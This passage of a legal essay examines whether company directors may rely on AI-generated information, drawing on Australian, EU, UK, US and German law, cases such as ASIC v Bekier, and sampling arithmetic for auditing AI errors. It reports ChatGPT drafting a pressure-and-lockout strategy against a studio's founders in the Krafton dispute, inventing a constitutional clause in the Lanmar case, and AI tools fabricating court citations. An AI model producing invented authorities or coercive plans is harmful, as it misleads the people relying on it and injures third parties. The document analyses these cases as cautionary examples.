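A testing routine designed for annual upgrades may not be enough for a model that changes more often. Aveni, a firm that publishes guidance on AI compliance, reports that in January 2026 Sheldon Mills of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked what reasonable steps would look like for someone relying on a model that "updates weekly". If a full retest takes three weeks, the manager could not finish testing one version before the next arrived. The lender would have to automate the tests, get the vendor to hold back updates, or use a different product.

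The error rate can also drift when nobody has changed the model. A system trained while interest rates were low may misjudge borrowers after rates rise. The law firm HSF Kramer advises financial firms that validating a system when they first deploy it is no longer enough, and that they should continuously track drift, deterioration and outliers. Simpson Grierson explains that section 130(2) of New Zealand's Companies Act protects a board only if it has monitored the delegate's use of the power "by reasonable methods properly used". Australia's statute does not mention monitoring, but directors there who have never done any will find it difficult to show that their belief was reasonable at all times.

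### Article 26(2) of the EU's AI Act

Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act, set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to assign human oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The high-risk category includes credit assessment, so the loan model would fall within it.

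The duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that it was due to start on 2 August 2026 for credit assessment and similar uses. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027. If a private lender's system is already in service before that date, the duty will apply only once the system's design changes significantly, so a lender that buys its loan model in early 2027 could remain exempt for years.

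Article 26(2) requires the overseer to be competent, whereas Australia's section 190(2) requires the directors to have reasonably believed that the overseer was competent. A lender that assigned oversight to an incompetent credit manager would breach the European rule even if its directors had good reason to trust that person. The European rule also requires the overseer to have authority and support, which the Australian section does not. A manager who understands where the system errs but has no authority to overrule it would fail the European test but could arguably pass the Australian one.

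The AI Act does not specify how much competence is "necessary". The 2026 regulation requires the Commission's guidelines to cover Article 26, which may clarify this. The regulation also softened the Act's general duty on AI literacy. Organisations must support their staff's learning but need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". An organisation could therefore meet the literacy duty with a training course. Article 26(2) would still require it to find someone who can do the job.

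Other provisions would make the problem in the loan example easier to discover. Under Article 13 of the AI Act, a high-risk system's instructions must state the level of accuracy that the provider tested and, "when appropriate", the system's performance for specific groups of people. A credit manager whose instructions reported a 12% error rate for recent arrivals could hardly claim not to know about it, though the words "when appropriate" give vendors some room to omit that figure. If the lender cannot identify the group without sensitive data, such as ethnicity, a new Article 4a permits, but does not require, deployers to process such data to detect bias under strict conditions.

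### Reasonable steps for senior managers in UK finance

Financial institutions in the EU can meet the AI Act's duty to monitor a system by following their own sector's governance rules. Britain is outside the Act but has a demanding set of such rules. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) summarises the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named individuals responsible for regulated activities and requires them to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches. One of the regime's conduct rules requires a senior manager to take reasonable steps to delegate only to "an appropriate person" and to oversee that person effectively, so the duty continues after the manager has chosen a good delegate. However, a regulator that wants to punish a senior manager for a breach in the manager's area must prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps, whereas Bell expects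 an Australian director to justify the trust.

The regulators have not specified what reasonable steps are for AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard finds part of the answer in older cases about introducing and migrating IT systems. In 2023, for example, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620. The bank's 2018 move to a new IT platform had left many customers unable to use their accounts. The PRA found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB adequately managed and supervised the supplier running the platform. A credit manager who accepts a vendor's word that a new model is better is in a somewhat similar position.

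Mills led a review of AI in retail finance for the FCA, which published it in July 2026. Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) describes the review's five levels of AI autonomy, in which the human's role changes from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. According to TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, the review found that the Senior Managers Regime would work at the three lower levels, but that opacity and drift would strain it once the human merely approves or observes. The claims manager who clicks "approve" on every figure is, in effect, at the fourth level.

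CMS's *The Mills Review* notes that firms did not ask for new rules on AI and that the meaning of "reasonable steps" remains open. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the FCA was expected to publish examples of good and poor practice before the end of 2026. *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime* separately sets out the UK government's aim to halve the regime's burden on firms while keeping individuals accountable.

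HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports that the FCA considers it reasonable to expect senior managers to have some understanding of the AI systems they are accountable for. Some firms object that it is unduly burdensome to hold managers to account for systems they do not fully understand. The firms are right if managers must understand how the model reached each answer, since its developers could not meet that standard. But it is not unduly burdensome to expect managers to know what the firm uses the model for, whom it serves badly and who would notice if it got worse, because a competent manager already knows as much about a large department of people.

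### Banks' rules on validating models

Long before chatbots, banks were using statistical models that their own managers could not follow, and regulators developed rules for using them. The US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another federal bank regulator, issued influential guidance in 2011. Banks were to check that a model's design was sound, monitor it in use, compare its predictions with what later happened, and validate it again after any material change. The PRA's principles, in effect since May 2024, apply to banks that use approved internal models to calculate their capital. These banks should keep an inventory of their models, rank them by risk, and have people independent of the developers validate them.

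The American guidance explicitly covered models whose workings a bank cannot inspect. If a vendor refused to reveal its code, the bank was still responsible for validating the product for its own use, but was to rely more on changing the inputs to see how the output changed and on comparing the model with alternatives. A claims or credit manager can test an opaque AI system in a fairly similar way. The check on design is harder to apply to such a system. An analyst can explain why a formula for predicting defaults should include income, but can say much less about why a language model should weigh an application letter in a particular way.

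The guidance also called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and get it changed. They need the competence to find a flaw, an incentive to report it, and enough influence to get something done about it. A credit manager whose bonus depends on the number of loans may be able to find the 12% error rate but have little incentive to look for it.

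Banks therefore divide the competence they need among different people. The lending staff know about borrowers, and the validators, who do not report to the people whose model they are testing, know about models. The insurer's board could copy this by leaving the claims manager in charge of settlements and having somebody else test the system and report directly to a board committee. The directors would then have grounds for believing the manager competent at the task, and separate grounds for believing that the manager's use of the system was sound. This would cost more than trusting the manager alone, and a company with thirty employees may have nobody to spare for the second role. For such a company, buying an independent test once a year and after each new version may be the most a court could reasonably expect.

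## When a director must ask further, and what an independent assessment involves

Few boards would order such a test without some cause for concern, and Australian law generally does not expect them to. Directors may rely on management without checking its work until they know of a fact that would make a prudent director suspicious, or should have discovered one by taking ordinary care. A director who meets such a fact, known as a red flag, must ask further. AI makes this rule harder to apply because a system's wrong answers usually look much like its right ones.

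### *Daniels v Anderson* and *ASIC v Healey*

The rule took its modern Australian form in *Daniels v Anderson* (1995). The electronics company AWA lost nearly $50 million on foreign exchange dealing in 1986 and 1987, while the manager responsible hid the losses and reported profits. The auditors noticed weak controls and told senior management but not the board. The New South Wales Court of Appeal held that the chief executive had been negligent but the non-executive directors had not. Two judges nevertheless adopted a warning from American cases, which Bell quotes, that directors may not shut their eyes to misconduct and then argue that they had no duty to look.

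In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), the directors of the Centro property group had approved 2007 accounts that listed roughly $2 billion of short-term debt as long-term and left out US$1.75 billion of guarantees. Management had prepared the accounts, and the auditors had not corrected them. Middleton J held that the directors breached their duty of care because they knew or should have known enough about the group's debts to notice the mistakes. They could leave the bookkeeping to others, but they had to understand the financial statements themselves and inquire further if something in them called for it.

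A red flag can be a mismatch between a paper and what the director already knows. The director can notice the mismatch without understanding the calculation behind a figure in the paper, so it makes little difference whether a person or an AI system produced the figure.

### What happened in *ASIC v Bekier*

In December 2022, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies, sued eleven current and former directors and executives of the casino operator Star Entertainment. Much of the case concerned junkets, businesses that bring wealthy gamblers to a casino. According to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026), turnover from Star's largest junket, Suncity, rose from about $2.1 billion in the 2017 financial year to $5.9 billion in 2019. Suncity had a private gaming room at Star called Salon 95, where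 people exchanged large amounts of cash. Lawyers Weekly's *The case against Star's chief legal officer* describes a May 2018 note from a Star investigator about a man who received $45,000 there although he was not part of the junket.

The rest of the case concerned China UnionPay bank cards. Star's customers used them to withdraw money for gambling, which UnionPay prohibited. When National Australia Bank asked what the customers were buying, Star's replies mentioned hotels, restaurants and tourism but not gambling.

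In March 2026, Lee J found that the chief executive, Matthias Bekier, and the general counsel and company secretary, Paula Martin, had breached their duty of care. Both knew important things that the board did not. Bekier had read an email about Salon 95 and reports in which the accounting firm KPMG found serious gaps in how Star vetted junkets, but did not make sure the board learned of the problems. Martin had received a report that Suncity "clearly involves a number of criminal enterprises". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *The Star Decision* recounts that she removed information about Suncity from a draft board paper. She also approved a misleading email to the bank.

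One finding against Bekier illustrates the duty to ask further. In March 2020 he received a letter stating that the card transactions had no gambling component. Lee (2026) recalls in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment)* that Bekier accepted he knew the statement was false. A reasonable director would then have asked for all of Star's communications with the bank, but Bekier did not.

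The seven non-executive directors won. Most of what they had seen was reassuring. An independent report for the casino regulator had found Star's systems adequate in December 2016, and a 2017 review by AUSTRAC, the financial crime agency, was positive. Management gave the directors only a summary of KPMG's findings, and the summary did not go into the gaps. An appendix to a 235-page board pack did mention that China had reportedly detained one junket operator over alleged money laundering, but the paper on that operator did not draw attention to it. Lee J held that reasonable non-executives would have assumed that management was handling these risks and would raise any serious problem.

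ASIC also relied on what the non-executives would have learned by asking. Ashurst's *When Management Fails the Board* explains that Lee J rejected this argument because the answer to a question cannot show that a reasonable director would have asked it. The same reasoning would protect directors whose company uses AI. If the credit manager's system gets 12% of recent arrivals' applications wrong, the fact that a simple test would have revealed this does not show that the directors should have asked for one.

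But the result does not mean that the non-executives did their job well. In the penalty judgment, Lee wrote that their success depended on how ASIC had pleaded its case, and that he was struck by how rarely they had pursued obvious lines of inquiry. Halstead, Brolsma and colleagues (2026) report in *ASIC v Bekier* that Bekier received a $700,000 penalty and a six-year ban from managing companies, and Martin a $400,000 penalty and a seven-year ban. Both have appealed. According to Lawyers Weekly's *Top casino lawyer challenges findings into disclosure duties*, Bekier disputes that a reasonable director would have asked for all the communications with the bank. The appeal could therefore clarify how much a director must do after seeing a red flag.

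### Lee J's remarks on AI

AI played no part in the events at Star. It came up because the non-executives argued that nobody could reasonably expect them to read board packs that ran to hundreds of pages and sometimes arrived minutes before a meeting. Lee J rejected the argument because a board can control what management sends it.

Lee J thought AI could help directors cope with long papers. But he warned against private reliance on computer summaries that no board policy regulates, and wrote that technology "may assist comprehension, but it cannot displace judgment", as Mallesons' *Section 180 in action* reports. Maddocks' *The unread board pack* (2026) adds that the policies he recommended would also cover management's use of AI to prepare the papers. His remarks do not bind later judges, because he did not need them to decide the case, but they are the only judicial guidance Australian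 directors have on the subject.

A summarising tool might well have found the entry about the detained junket operator. A director who had read the summary would have found it much harder to argue that nothing had aroused suspicion. So directors who use AI to read their papers may be alerted to red flags they would otherwise have missed, and will then have to act on them.

### When management does not disclose its use of AI

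Suppose the insurer's claims manager gives the board a well-argued paper on reserves without mentioning that a chatbot wrote most of it and that nobody checked the figures. If the directors neither know nor should know that a chatbot was involved, the faults of chatbots give them no reason to suspect the paper. If the paper is badly wrong, the directors are in much the same position as Star's non-executives. A manager senior enough to count as an officer may be in Martin's position, having kept a material risk from the board. Nobody would expect the manager to disclose the use of AI if it had only corrected the grammar.

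This gives directors a reason not to ask about AI, because the answer may oblige them to investigate, and they may keep their protection if they never ask. The main restraint is that the rule also covers what directors should have known. In a 2024 report that Bell quotes, ASIC told directors to be aware of how their companies use AI and how far they themselves rely on information it generates. By late 2026, few directors could credibly say it had never occurred to them that staff might use AI, but that general awareness is different from knowing that this reserve figure came from a chatbot.

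A court would probably ask whether the board had ever raised the subject. Directors who asked the claims manager and got a false answer would be in a strong position, because the present rule does not require them to assume that managers lie. Directors who had never asked would have to argue that ordinary care did not require them to ask, and that argument gets weaker as AI becomes more common.

### Whether AI's known faults are always a red flag

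It is unsettled whether knowing that management used AI is enough on its own to oblige directors to ask further. AI's tendency to invent facts and its other faults are now common knowledge.

One answer is that an AI tool's known faults are always enough to require a director to inquire. Section 190(2), on delegation, requires inquiry "if the circumstances indicated the need for inquiry", and those circumstances need not be suspicious. A delegate's use of a tool with well-known faults is arguably such a circumstance. Bell's view that directors must justify their trust in light of AI's known limits tends to support this answer. Goodwin (2026), an American law firm, takes a similar view of the duty of care, saying that directors who inform themselves through AI must be reasonably informed about it.

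A practical argument also supports this answer. The present rule works tolerably well for people because human failures often leave traces others can notice, as the auditors did at AWA. An AI system that invents a figure presents it as fluently as a correct one, so directors who wait for a warning may get none before the company loses money.

The other answer is that only specific warning signs count. Lee J spoke of facts suggesting that "something is amiss", and knowing that chatbots sometimes invent figures does not suggest that anything is amiss with a particular board paper. Everybody also knows that accountants make mistakes and that a few traders hide losses, but no court treats every set of accounts as suspicious for that reason. If AI's faults always counted as a warning sign, directors would lose the right to rely without verification on any work that involved AI, which may soon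 be nearly all of it. They would probably respond by putting a standard question and reply in every board paper.

The facts of *Bekier* support the second answer. Junkets are well known to carry a risk of money laundering. This general risk did not oblige the non-executives to seek fresh information about the integrity of long-standing customers, but they also had the 2016 report and the AUSTRAC review, which indicated that somebody was managing the risk. A board that has never seen a test of its AI system has no comparable indication that somebody is managing the system's risks.

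On the present law, AI's known faults are probably a good reason for directors to ask some general questions when a company starts using a system for important work, including whether somebody competent has tested it for that purpose and who will notice if it gets worse. If the answers were satisfactory, the directors could rely on the work until a specific warning appeared, such as a paper that cites a document nobody can find, two different figures for the same thing, a run of complaints from one group of customers, or news that the vendor has replaced the model. No court has yet adopted this view or either of the others.

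### Independent assessment of an unexplained answer

The presumption in section 189 requires an independent assessment even if the directors have seen no red flag. Bell asks how they could make one when it may be impossible to know what data an AI system's advice is based on or how the system reached it.

The provision requires directors to assess "the information or advice", not the process that produced it. Directors already assess an actuary's figure by comparing it with other things they know, without rebuilding the actuary's model. If an independent assessment meant following the reasoning, the presumption would never apply to the output of an opaque system, even if a competent employee had presented it.

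Suppose the insurer reserved $380 million last year, and the number of claims has since grown by 15% with no change in their average cost. The directors would expect a reserve of about $437 million. If the system proposes $400 million, any director can see from simple arithmetic that the gap needs explaining. The directors could also ask whether the figure covers every type of policy, and whether the company could survive if it were 20% too low.

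The director's assessment also has to be independent, and asking the chatbot whether its own figure is right does not meet that requirement. Asking a chatbot from another company is only a little better, because the two may have been trained on much of the same material and may make the same mistakes.

Comparisons of this kind reveal large errors but not modest ones. If the right figure is $460 million, a proposal of $435 million would look sensible. An actuary's figure could be wrong by the same amount, but the directors could question the actuary about it. For an opaque system, the directors need other evidence of its accuracy. If they have none, it is hard to see what their assessment adds beyond a feeling that the figure looks about right.

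### The consciously made judgment in *ASIC v Rich*

*ASIC v Rich* (2009) arose from the collapse of the telecommunications company One.Tel in 2001. ASIC lost its case against two former executives, but Austin J's account of the business judgment rule has guided Australian courts since. He required a consciously made decision with some rational reasoning behind it, though the reasoning did not have to be convincing.

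The business judgment rule protects even a chief executive only if he made a conscious decision. Bekier invoked the rule over Star's dealings with junkets, but he gave evidence that he had not turned his mind to the matter, so Lee J found no judgment to protect. Corrs' *Governance accountability after ASIC v Bekier & Ors* adds that the rule does not cover a board's ongoing supervision and monitoring. It could therefore protect a decision to adopt the claims system but not years of failing to monitor it.

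A director can meet Austin J's test even if the system is opaque, because the test looks to the director's own reasoning. A director might reason that the system's estimate was within 3% of the final cost in each of the past five years, that this year's figure fits the growth in claims, and that a second opinion would delay the accounts. That is a rational basis for adopting the figure, and the company secretary can record it in the minutes. The fact that the system recommended something is hardly a reason to adopt it unless the director has some grounds for thinking the system's recommendations are good.

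Such a ground is harder to find for a one-off decision. A chatbot that recommends buying a particular competitor has no record of buying competitors for the director to point to. The director would need reasons based on the competitor itself, such as its customers, debts and price. Those reasons can come from the chatbot, as long as the director has considered them and finds them persuasive.

### German and American tests for relying on experts

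Courts elsewhere have set out in more detail what people must do before relying on an expert whose work they cannot repeat. In *ISION* (2011), Germany's Federal Court of Justice dealt with an unlawful share issue on which the company had used lawyers. It held that managers who lack the necessary expertise may rely on an adviser under certain conditions. They must give the adviser a full account of the facts and the relevant documents, the adviser must be independent and qualified in the matter, and the managers must then carefully check that the advice is plausible. In 2015 the same court explained that managers can check plausibility without redoing the legal analysis. They must consider whether the adviser had all the necessary information, took it into account, and gave consistent answers to the questions a layperson would ask.

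The US Tax Court set out a similar test in *Neonatology Associates v Commissioner* (2000). Several medical practices had deducted payments into benefit plans that largely bought life insurance for the practices' owners. A taxpayer who pleads reliance on an adviser to avoid a penalty must show that the adviser was a competent professional with enough expertise, that the taxpayer supplied accurate and complete information, and that the taxpayer relied on the advice in good faith. The doctors failed this test because they had trusted insurance agents who were selling the scheme and were not tax experts.

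*Howard v Shay* (1996) concerned an employee share plan that sold its stock to a company insider at a price based on an accounting firm's valuation. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that the people running a pension or share plan must investigate the expert's qualifications, give the expert complete and accurate information, and make sure that relying on the advice is reasonably justified. That includes questioning assumptions that do not make sense, which the people running this plan had not done adequately.

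| Test | What the person relying must do | How far this is possible with an opaque system |
|---|---|---|
| Section 189 (Australia) | Assess the information or advice independently | Possible for the output, though not for the reasoning |
| *ISION* (Germany) | Fully inform an independent, qualified adviser and check that the advice is plausible | Inputs and contradictions are checkable, but software is not a qualified adviser |
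| *Neonatology Associates* (US tax) | Choose a competent professional, supply accurate information and rely in good faith | Inputs are checkable; the professional has to be a person |
| *Howard v Shay* (US pensions) | Investigate qualifications, supply complete information and make certain that reliance is justified | Inputs and test results are checkable; assumptions often are not |

None of these tests requires anyone to trace the expert's thinking. All three foreign tests require that the expert had the right information, which can be easier to check for an AI system than for a person. If the insurer keeps logs, a reviewer can quickly check whether the system received all three medical reports before it valued an injury. It is harder to tell whether the system used them properly, but the reviewer can remove one report, run the claim again and see whether the figure changes.

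The German check for contradictions is less useful than it sounds, because a chatbot can nearly always produce a consistent answer to a single question. In the lending experiment described earlier, each of the model's two explanations looked sensible until someone compared them. A plausibility check on an AI system should therefore compare similar cases.

*Neonatology Associates* also suggests caution about a vendor's assurances. The agents who misled the doctors made their living selling the scheme, and an AI vendor has a similar interest in the sale. The vendor may know far more about its product than the agents knew about tax, but an independent test would still be better evidence than its assurances.

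### What a random sample can show

For decisions that a system makes in large numbers, a reviewer can learn something about its accuracy by checking a random sample. Suppose the system errs in a share *p* of cases, and the reviewer recognises a share *d* of the errors. Each case in the sample then has a probability *pd* of revealing an error, and the probability that *n* cases reveal none is (1 − *pd*)ⁿ. To have a probability *c* of seeing at least one error, the reviewer needs

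*n* ≥ ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *pd*).

For a 95% chance, the numbers are:

| Error rate | Cases needed if the reviewer recognises every error | Cases needed if the reviewer recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 24 | 49 |
| 2% | 149 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

Dividing 3 by *pd* gives nearly the same results.

If a reviewer who recognises every error checks 149 random claims and finds nothing wrong, the insurer can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 2%. If the reviewer recognises only half the errors, the same result shows only that the rate is probably below 4%. A clean result therefore means little until somebody has measured what share of errors the reviewer catches, for example by planting some.

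The time needed rises quickly as errors become rarer. At twenty minutes a claim, 149 claims take about 50 hours and 2,995 take about 1,000, or roughly half a year of one person's work. A system that settles 10,000 claims a year with an error rate of 0.1% makes about ten mistakes a year. Spending half a year looking for one of them would be wasteful if they are all small, but one could be a $4 million payment. The insurer would do better to have someone check every very large payment than to rely on a random sample to find such a mistake.

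A reviewer who checked 24 of the lender's applications from recent arrivals would probably find an error, but a reviewer sampling from all applicants would have to check about 480 applications to include 24 from recent arrivals.

The formula gives only the chance of seeing an error. Finding one proves that the system makes errors but gives little indication of how often. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer chose the cases at random. If the manager picks the files, or takes them all from one quiet week, the numbers in the table don't apply.

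Sampling is much less useful for the reserve, because the insurer sets only one figure a year. The staff could run the system on data from the past ten years and compare its estimates with what the claims eventually cost. But ten years without a serious error would show, with the same 95% confidence, only that the system goes seriously wrong no more than about a quarter of the time. The board would probably learn more from a separate estimate by an actuary. Sampling therefore helps directors who have delegated thousands of decisions under section 190 more than it helps those who want to rely on a single figure under section 189.

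Directors do not have to review the 149 claims themselves. They can ask whether somebody has, how that person chose the claims and what they found. It is less clear whether reading that person's report would count as an independent assessment under section 189, since the directors would be relying on someone else's work to assess the system's output. The report would at least give them something to assess besides the figure.

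### The disclosures that Bell suggests

A board cannot ask any of this about AI that it does not know management has used. Bell suggests that boards adopt policies requiring management to tell them:

- whether it used AI in preparing board reports, advice and recommendations;
- what that involved, including how it obtained the AI-generated information and what it did to verify it; and
- whether it considers the information reliable and accurate.

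Sharry, Hanson and colleagues (2026) recommend in *The role of AI in corporate governance* that directors be equally open about using AI to digest the papers.

Such a policy would largely remove the incentive not to ask, because management would have to address the use of AI in every paper. A manager who concealed it would be breaking an express rule, and directors who had received a false statement could show why they had trusted the paper. The policy would take very little effort, though management might soon attach the same paragraph to every report. A board could prevent some of that by exempting trivial uses such as spelling correction and asking for detail only where AI supplied a figure, a forecast or a recommendation.

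The details of how the information was verified are the most valuable part of the paper. Management's opinion that the information is reliable adds little, because management would probably not have submitted the paper otherwise. A statement that a reviewer checked 149 randomly chosen claims and found four errors, all in injury claims, is far more useful. It is also a red flag, and directors who read it would have to ask about the injury claims.

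## How courts have treated people who relied on AI output

Courts have generally held people who relied on AI output responsible for the results, much as if they had done the work themselves. But the best-known rulings concern contracts, disputes between shareholders and lawyers' duties to the court, and none decided whether the law protects a director who trusted a delegate. In two of these cases, company leaders took advice directly from ChatGPT. In the others, someone relied on a person who had used AI, as the insurer's board relies on its claims manager.

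### Krafton's attempt to avoid an earnout

In 2021 the South Korean games company Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the game *Subnautica*, for $500 million. Krafton also promised an earnout, a further payment of up to $250 million that depended on the studio's later revenue. The contract left the studio's two founders and Ted Gill, who managed the business, in operational control. Krafton could dismiss them only for cause, such as fraud or gross misconduct. The dispute that followed went to trial in Delaware's Court of Chancery, and *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026) sets out the facts.

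In May 2025 Krafton's finance staff forecast that releasing *Subnautica 2* that August would trigger an earnout of about $192 million. Krafton's analysis valued the game's entire studio at about $94 million. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, already thought the company had overpaid and feared looking like a "pushover". He wrote that a director who was a pushover would be breaching fiduciary duty.

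On 2 June a colleague, Maria Park, warned Kim that Krafton would probably still owe the earnout if it dismissed the three for cause, and that doing so could lead to a lawsuit and harm its reputation. Kim then asked ChatGPT, which answered that the earnout would be "difficult to cancel". He complained to Park about the contract and kept asking ChatGPT. At ChatGPT's suggestion he set up a task force, called Project X, to negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio. ChatGPT also generated a strategy in case there was no deal. It recommended telling the public that Krafton's priorities were quality and the fans' trust, locking down the rights to publish the game, preparing material for a legal defence, and combining pressure on the studio with incentives.

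Krafton followed most of these recommendations over the next month. It posted a message to fans that falsely said the founders were considering an invitation to lead the game's development again. It took control of the studio's page on Steam, the online store, so that the studio could not release the game. On 1 July it dismissed all three leaders, and the only reason it gave was that they intended to release the game too early.

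In March 2026 Will held that Krafton had breached the contract. By then Krafton was defending the dismissals on the new grounds that the founders had stepped back from their old jobs and that all three had downloaded large amounts of company data. Will found that these were pretexts, and that Krafton had long known about the founders' smaller roles and accepted them. The court reinstated Gill, but not the founders, and gave him authority over the game's early release. It also extended the earnout deadline by 258 days, to 15 September 2026, and let the sellers choose to add six more months. Will left any money damages to a second phase of the case.

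ChatGPT accurately answered that Kim's aim was probably out of reach before it gave him the plan, so he was not a director misled by an invented fact. A colleague gave him the same warning at around the same time. A lawyer asked for the same plan would probably have repeated the warning and might have refused to write the plan.

The chats mattered as evidence, but the breach did not depend on the use of AI, and Krafton would presumably have lost if a consultant had written the strategy. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Reinstates CEO After AI-Aided Earnout Takeover* (2026) notes that Will cited extensive AI-generated evidence. Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, including the chat in which he learned that the earnout would be hard to cancel. The court knew about that answer because Kim had repeated it to Park in a message, and about the strategy because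 he had shared it with another executive. To show that they had used a chatbot carefully, a director would need the kind of logs that Kim deleted.

### The Lanmar directors' plan to remove a colleague

*WLLHLL Holdings v Drebber* concerned Lanmar, a Canberra consulting firm with about 40 employees that works mainly for Australia's Department of Defence. Its three directors, Drew Landes, Martin Drebber and Peter O'Connor, each controlled a third of its shares. In early 2025 Drebber and O'Connor decided that Landes was not contributing enough and asked ChatGPT how to deal with him. ChatGPT's advice was wrong from the start. Justice Ashley Black of the New South Wales Supreme Court decided the case in July 2026, under the name *In the matter of Lanmar Pty Ltd (No 2)*. Cole and Cooper recount what followed the advice, and the court's decision, in *When artificial intelligence and the law collide*.

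ChatGPT generated a document headed "HR problem resolution", which treated Landes as an employee. It suggested steps such as moving business opportunities to companies that did not include him, which could have put Drebber and O'Connor in breach of their own duties to Lanmar. The final step would have left Landes as little more than a passive shareholder. *AI in the boardroom* (Neely, 2026) reports that ChatGPT also cited a clause that was not in the company's constitution.

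When the two directors presented the plan to Landes, he replied in writing that he was a director, not a member of staff. They went ahead anyway, according to Australasian Lawyer's *NSW Supreme Court orders Lanmar directors to sell firm*. His reply was a very clear warning, because he had identified the exact mistake in the advice and any company lawyer could have confirmed it in a short phone call.

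Over the following months Drebber and O'Connor hired staff without Landes, excluded him from a large navy tender, told the company's bankers not to speak to him and held back dividends. Black J found that this was oppression under section 232 of the Corporations Act, which protects shareholders from commercially unfair treatment. The two directors may well have sincerely believed that Landes was underperforming, but they had shut him out of management without giving his company a reasonable way to sell its shares. Black J wrote that ChatGPT "did not prove to be a prudent choice of adviser" on Australian corporate law, and noted that the pair's research had not included taking legal advice.

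Black J appointed a receiver to sell all the shares in Lanmar, including those that Drebber and O'Connor controlled. Landes's side had wanted the other two to buy it out, and Landes had earlier offered to sell for $8.1 million. But both sides' expert valuations, like ChatGPT's advice in the case, were poor. Black J rejected them, partly because they relied on unclear forecasts and did not deal properly with Lanmar's dependence on the navy contract. With no reliable value for the shares, he could not order a buy-out.

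Cole and Cooper probably overstate the point when they call the treatment of Landes as an employee "the ultimate catalyst for the entire dispute". The two directors' text messages show that they wanted Landes out before they asked ChatGPT, and Lawyerly reports that they relied on it only "in part". Bad advice probably affected how they went about removing Landes more than their wish to do so. Cole and Cooper explain that a lawyer could have told them to make a reasonable offer for Landes's shares, which might have cured the oppression.

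Black J also suspected that O'Connor had used ChatGPT to draft a board resolution, because the resolution referred to a director as "he or she" when all three directors were men. The phrase is weak evidence, since lawyers' templates often contain it.

### Lawyers who trusted their colleagues' citations

Lawyers sometimes file documents citing court decisions that a chatbot invented. In *Blame the chatbot*, Neilson (2026) described the misuse of generative AI as a regular feature of Australian courtrooms and disciplinary investigations by August 2026. The most important cases for directors are those in which one person used the AI and another signed or filed the document.

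Three lawyers signed a filing in *Wadsworth v Walmart*, a Wyoming case. One of them, Rudwin Ayala, had drafted it and used his firm's own AI tool to add case law. Eight of the nine cases cited in the filing did not exist. The other two lawyers had not read it before it was filed. In February 2025 Judge Kelly Rankin fined Ayala $3,000 and revoked his permission to appear in the case, and fined each of the others $1,000.

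Rankin applied Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, under which a lawyer who signs a court document certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into it. The US Supreme Court held in *Pavelic & LeFlore v Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989) that this responsibility is personal and that the signer cannot delegate it. Trusting an experienced colleague was therefore no defence for Ayala's co-signers.

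Bell distinguishes AI tools built for a particular company from public ones such as ChatGPT, which may carry greater risks because of the quality of their data. Ayala used his firm's in-house tool, and it still produced eight imaginary cases.

In *Johnson v Dunn*, decided in Alabama in July 2025, lawyers from the firm Butler Snow were defending the state's former prisons chief. Matthew Reeves, a partner, reviewed two motions that his colleague William Cranford had drafted, and added citations from ChatGPT without checking them. Cranford did not check the additions, and neither did William Lunsford, the head of their practice group, whose name was also on the motions. Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded all three, disqualified them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She also ordered them to give her decision to their clients and to the opposing lawyers and judges in their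 other cases. She thought fines had done too little to deter other lawyers.

Manasco did not sanction Butler Snow or two other lawyers who had played no part in the motions. The firm had warned its lawyers about invented citations and restricted their use of AI for legal research. When the problem emerged, it had outside lawyers check its other filings.

The result was nearly the opposite in *Lacey v State Farm*, decided in California in May 2025, where the law firms paid and the individual lawyers did not. A lawyer at one firm used several AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to lawyers at another firm, K&L Gates, without telling them how he had produced it. The K&L Gates lawyers turned it into a brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations, and about nine of the 27 were wrong, including at least two that cited nonexistent cases.

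Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle disputes over evidence, asked about two of the citations. K&L Gates removed those two and refiled the brief, which still contained at least six other errors. Wilner rejected the request that the brief supported and ordered the two firms to pay about $31,000. He did not sanction the individual lawyers, whose apologies he accepted as sincere.

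The High Court in London considered two cases together in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* in June 2025. In one, a junior barrister had cited five invented cases in a homeless man's claim against the council. When the council's lawyers could not find them, the law centre that had instructed her dismissed the problem as minor citation errors. The barrister denied using AI, but the court concluded that she had either used it or deliberately included false cases. It referred her and her instructing solicitor to their regulators. It could have started contempt proceedings against her but decided not to, partly because she was very junior and questions remained about her supervision.

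In the other case, *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, a solicitor relied on legal research that his client had done using AI. Of the 45 cases cited, 18 did not exist. The court referred the solicitor to his regulator too.

Dame Victoria Sharp, who gave the judgment, said that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, even if someone else used the AI. She compared this duty to a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work. On that view, AI adds no new duty, because a lawyer who files a trainee's research without checking it is already at fault.

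### Deloitte's refund to the Australian government

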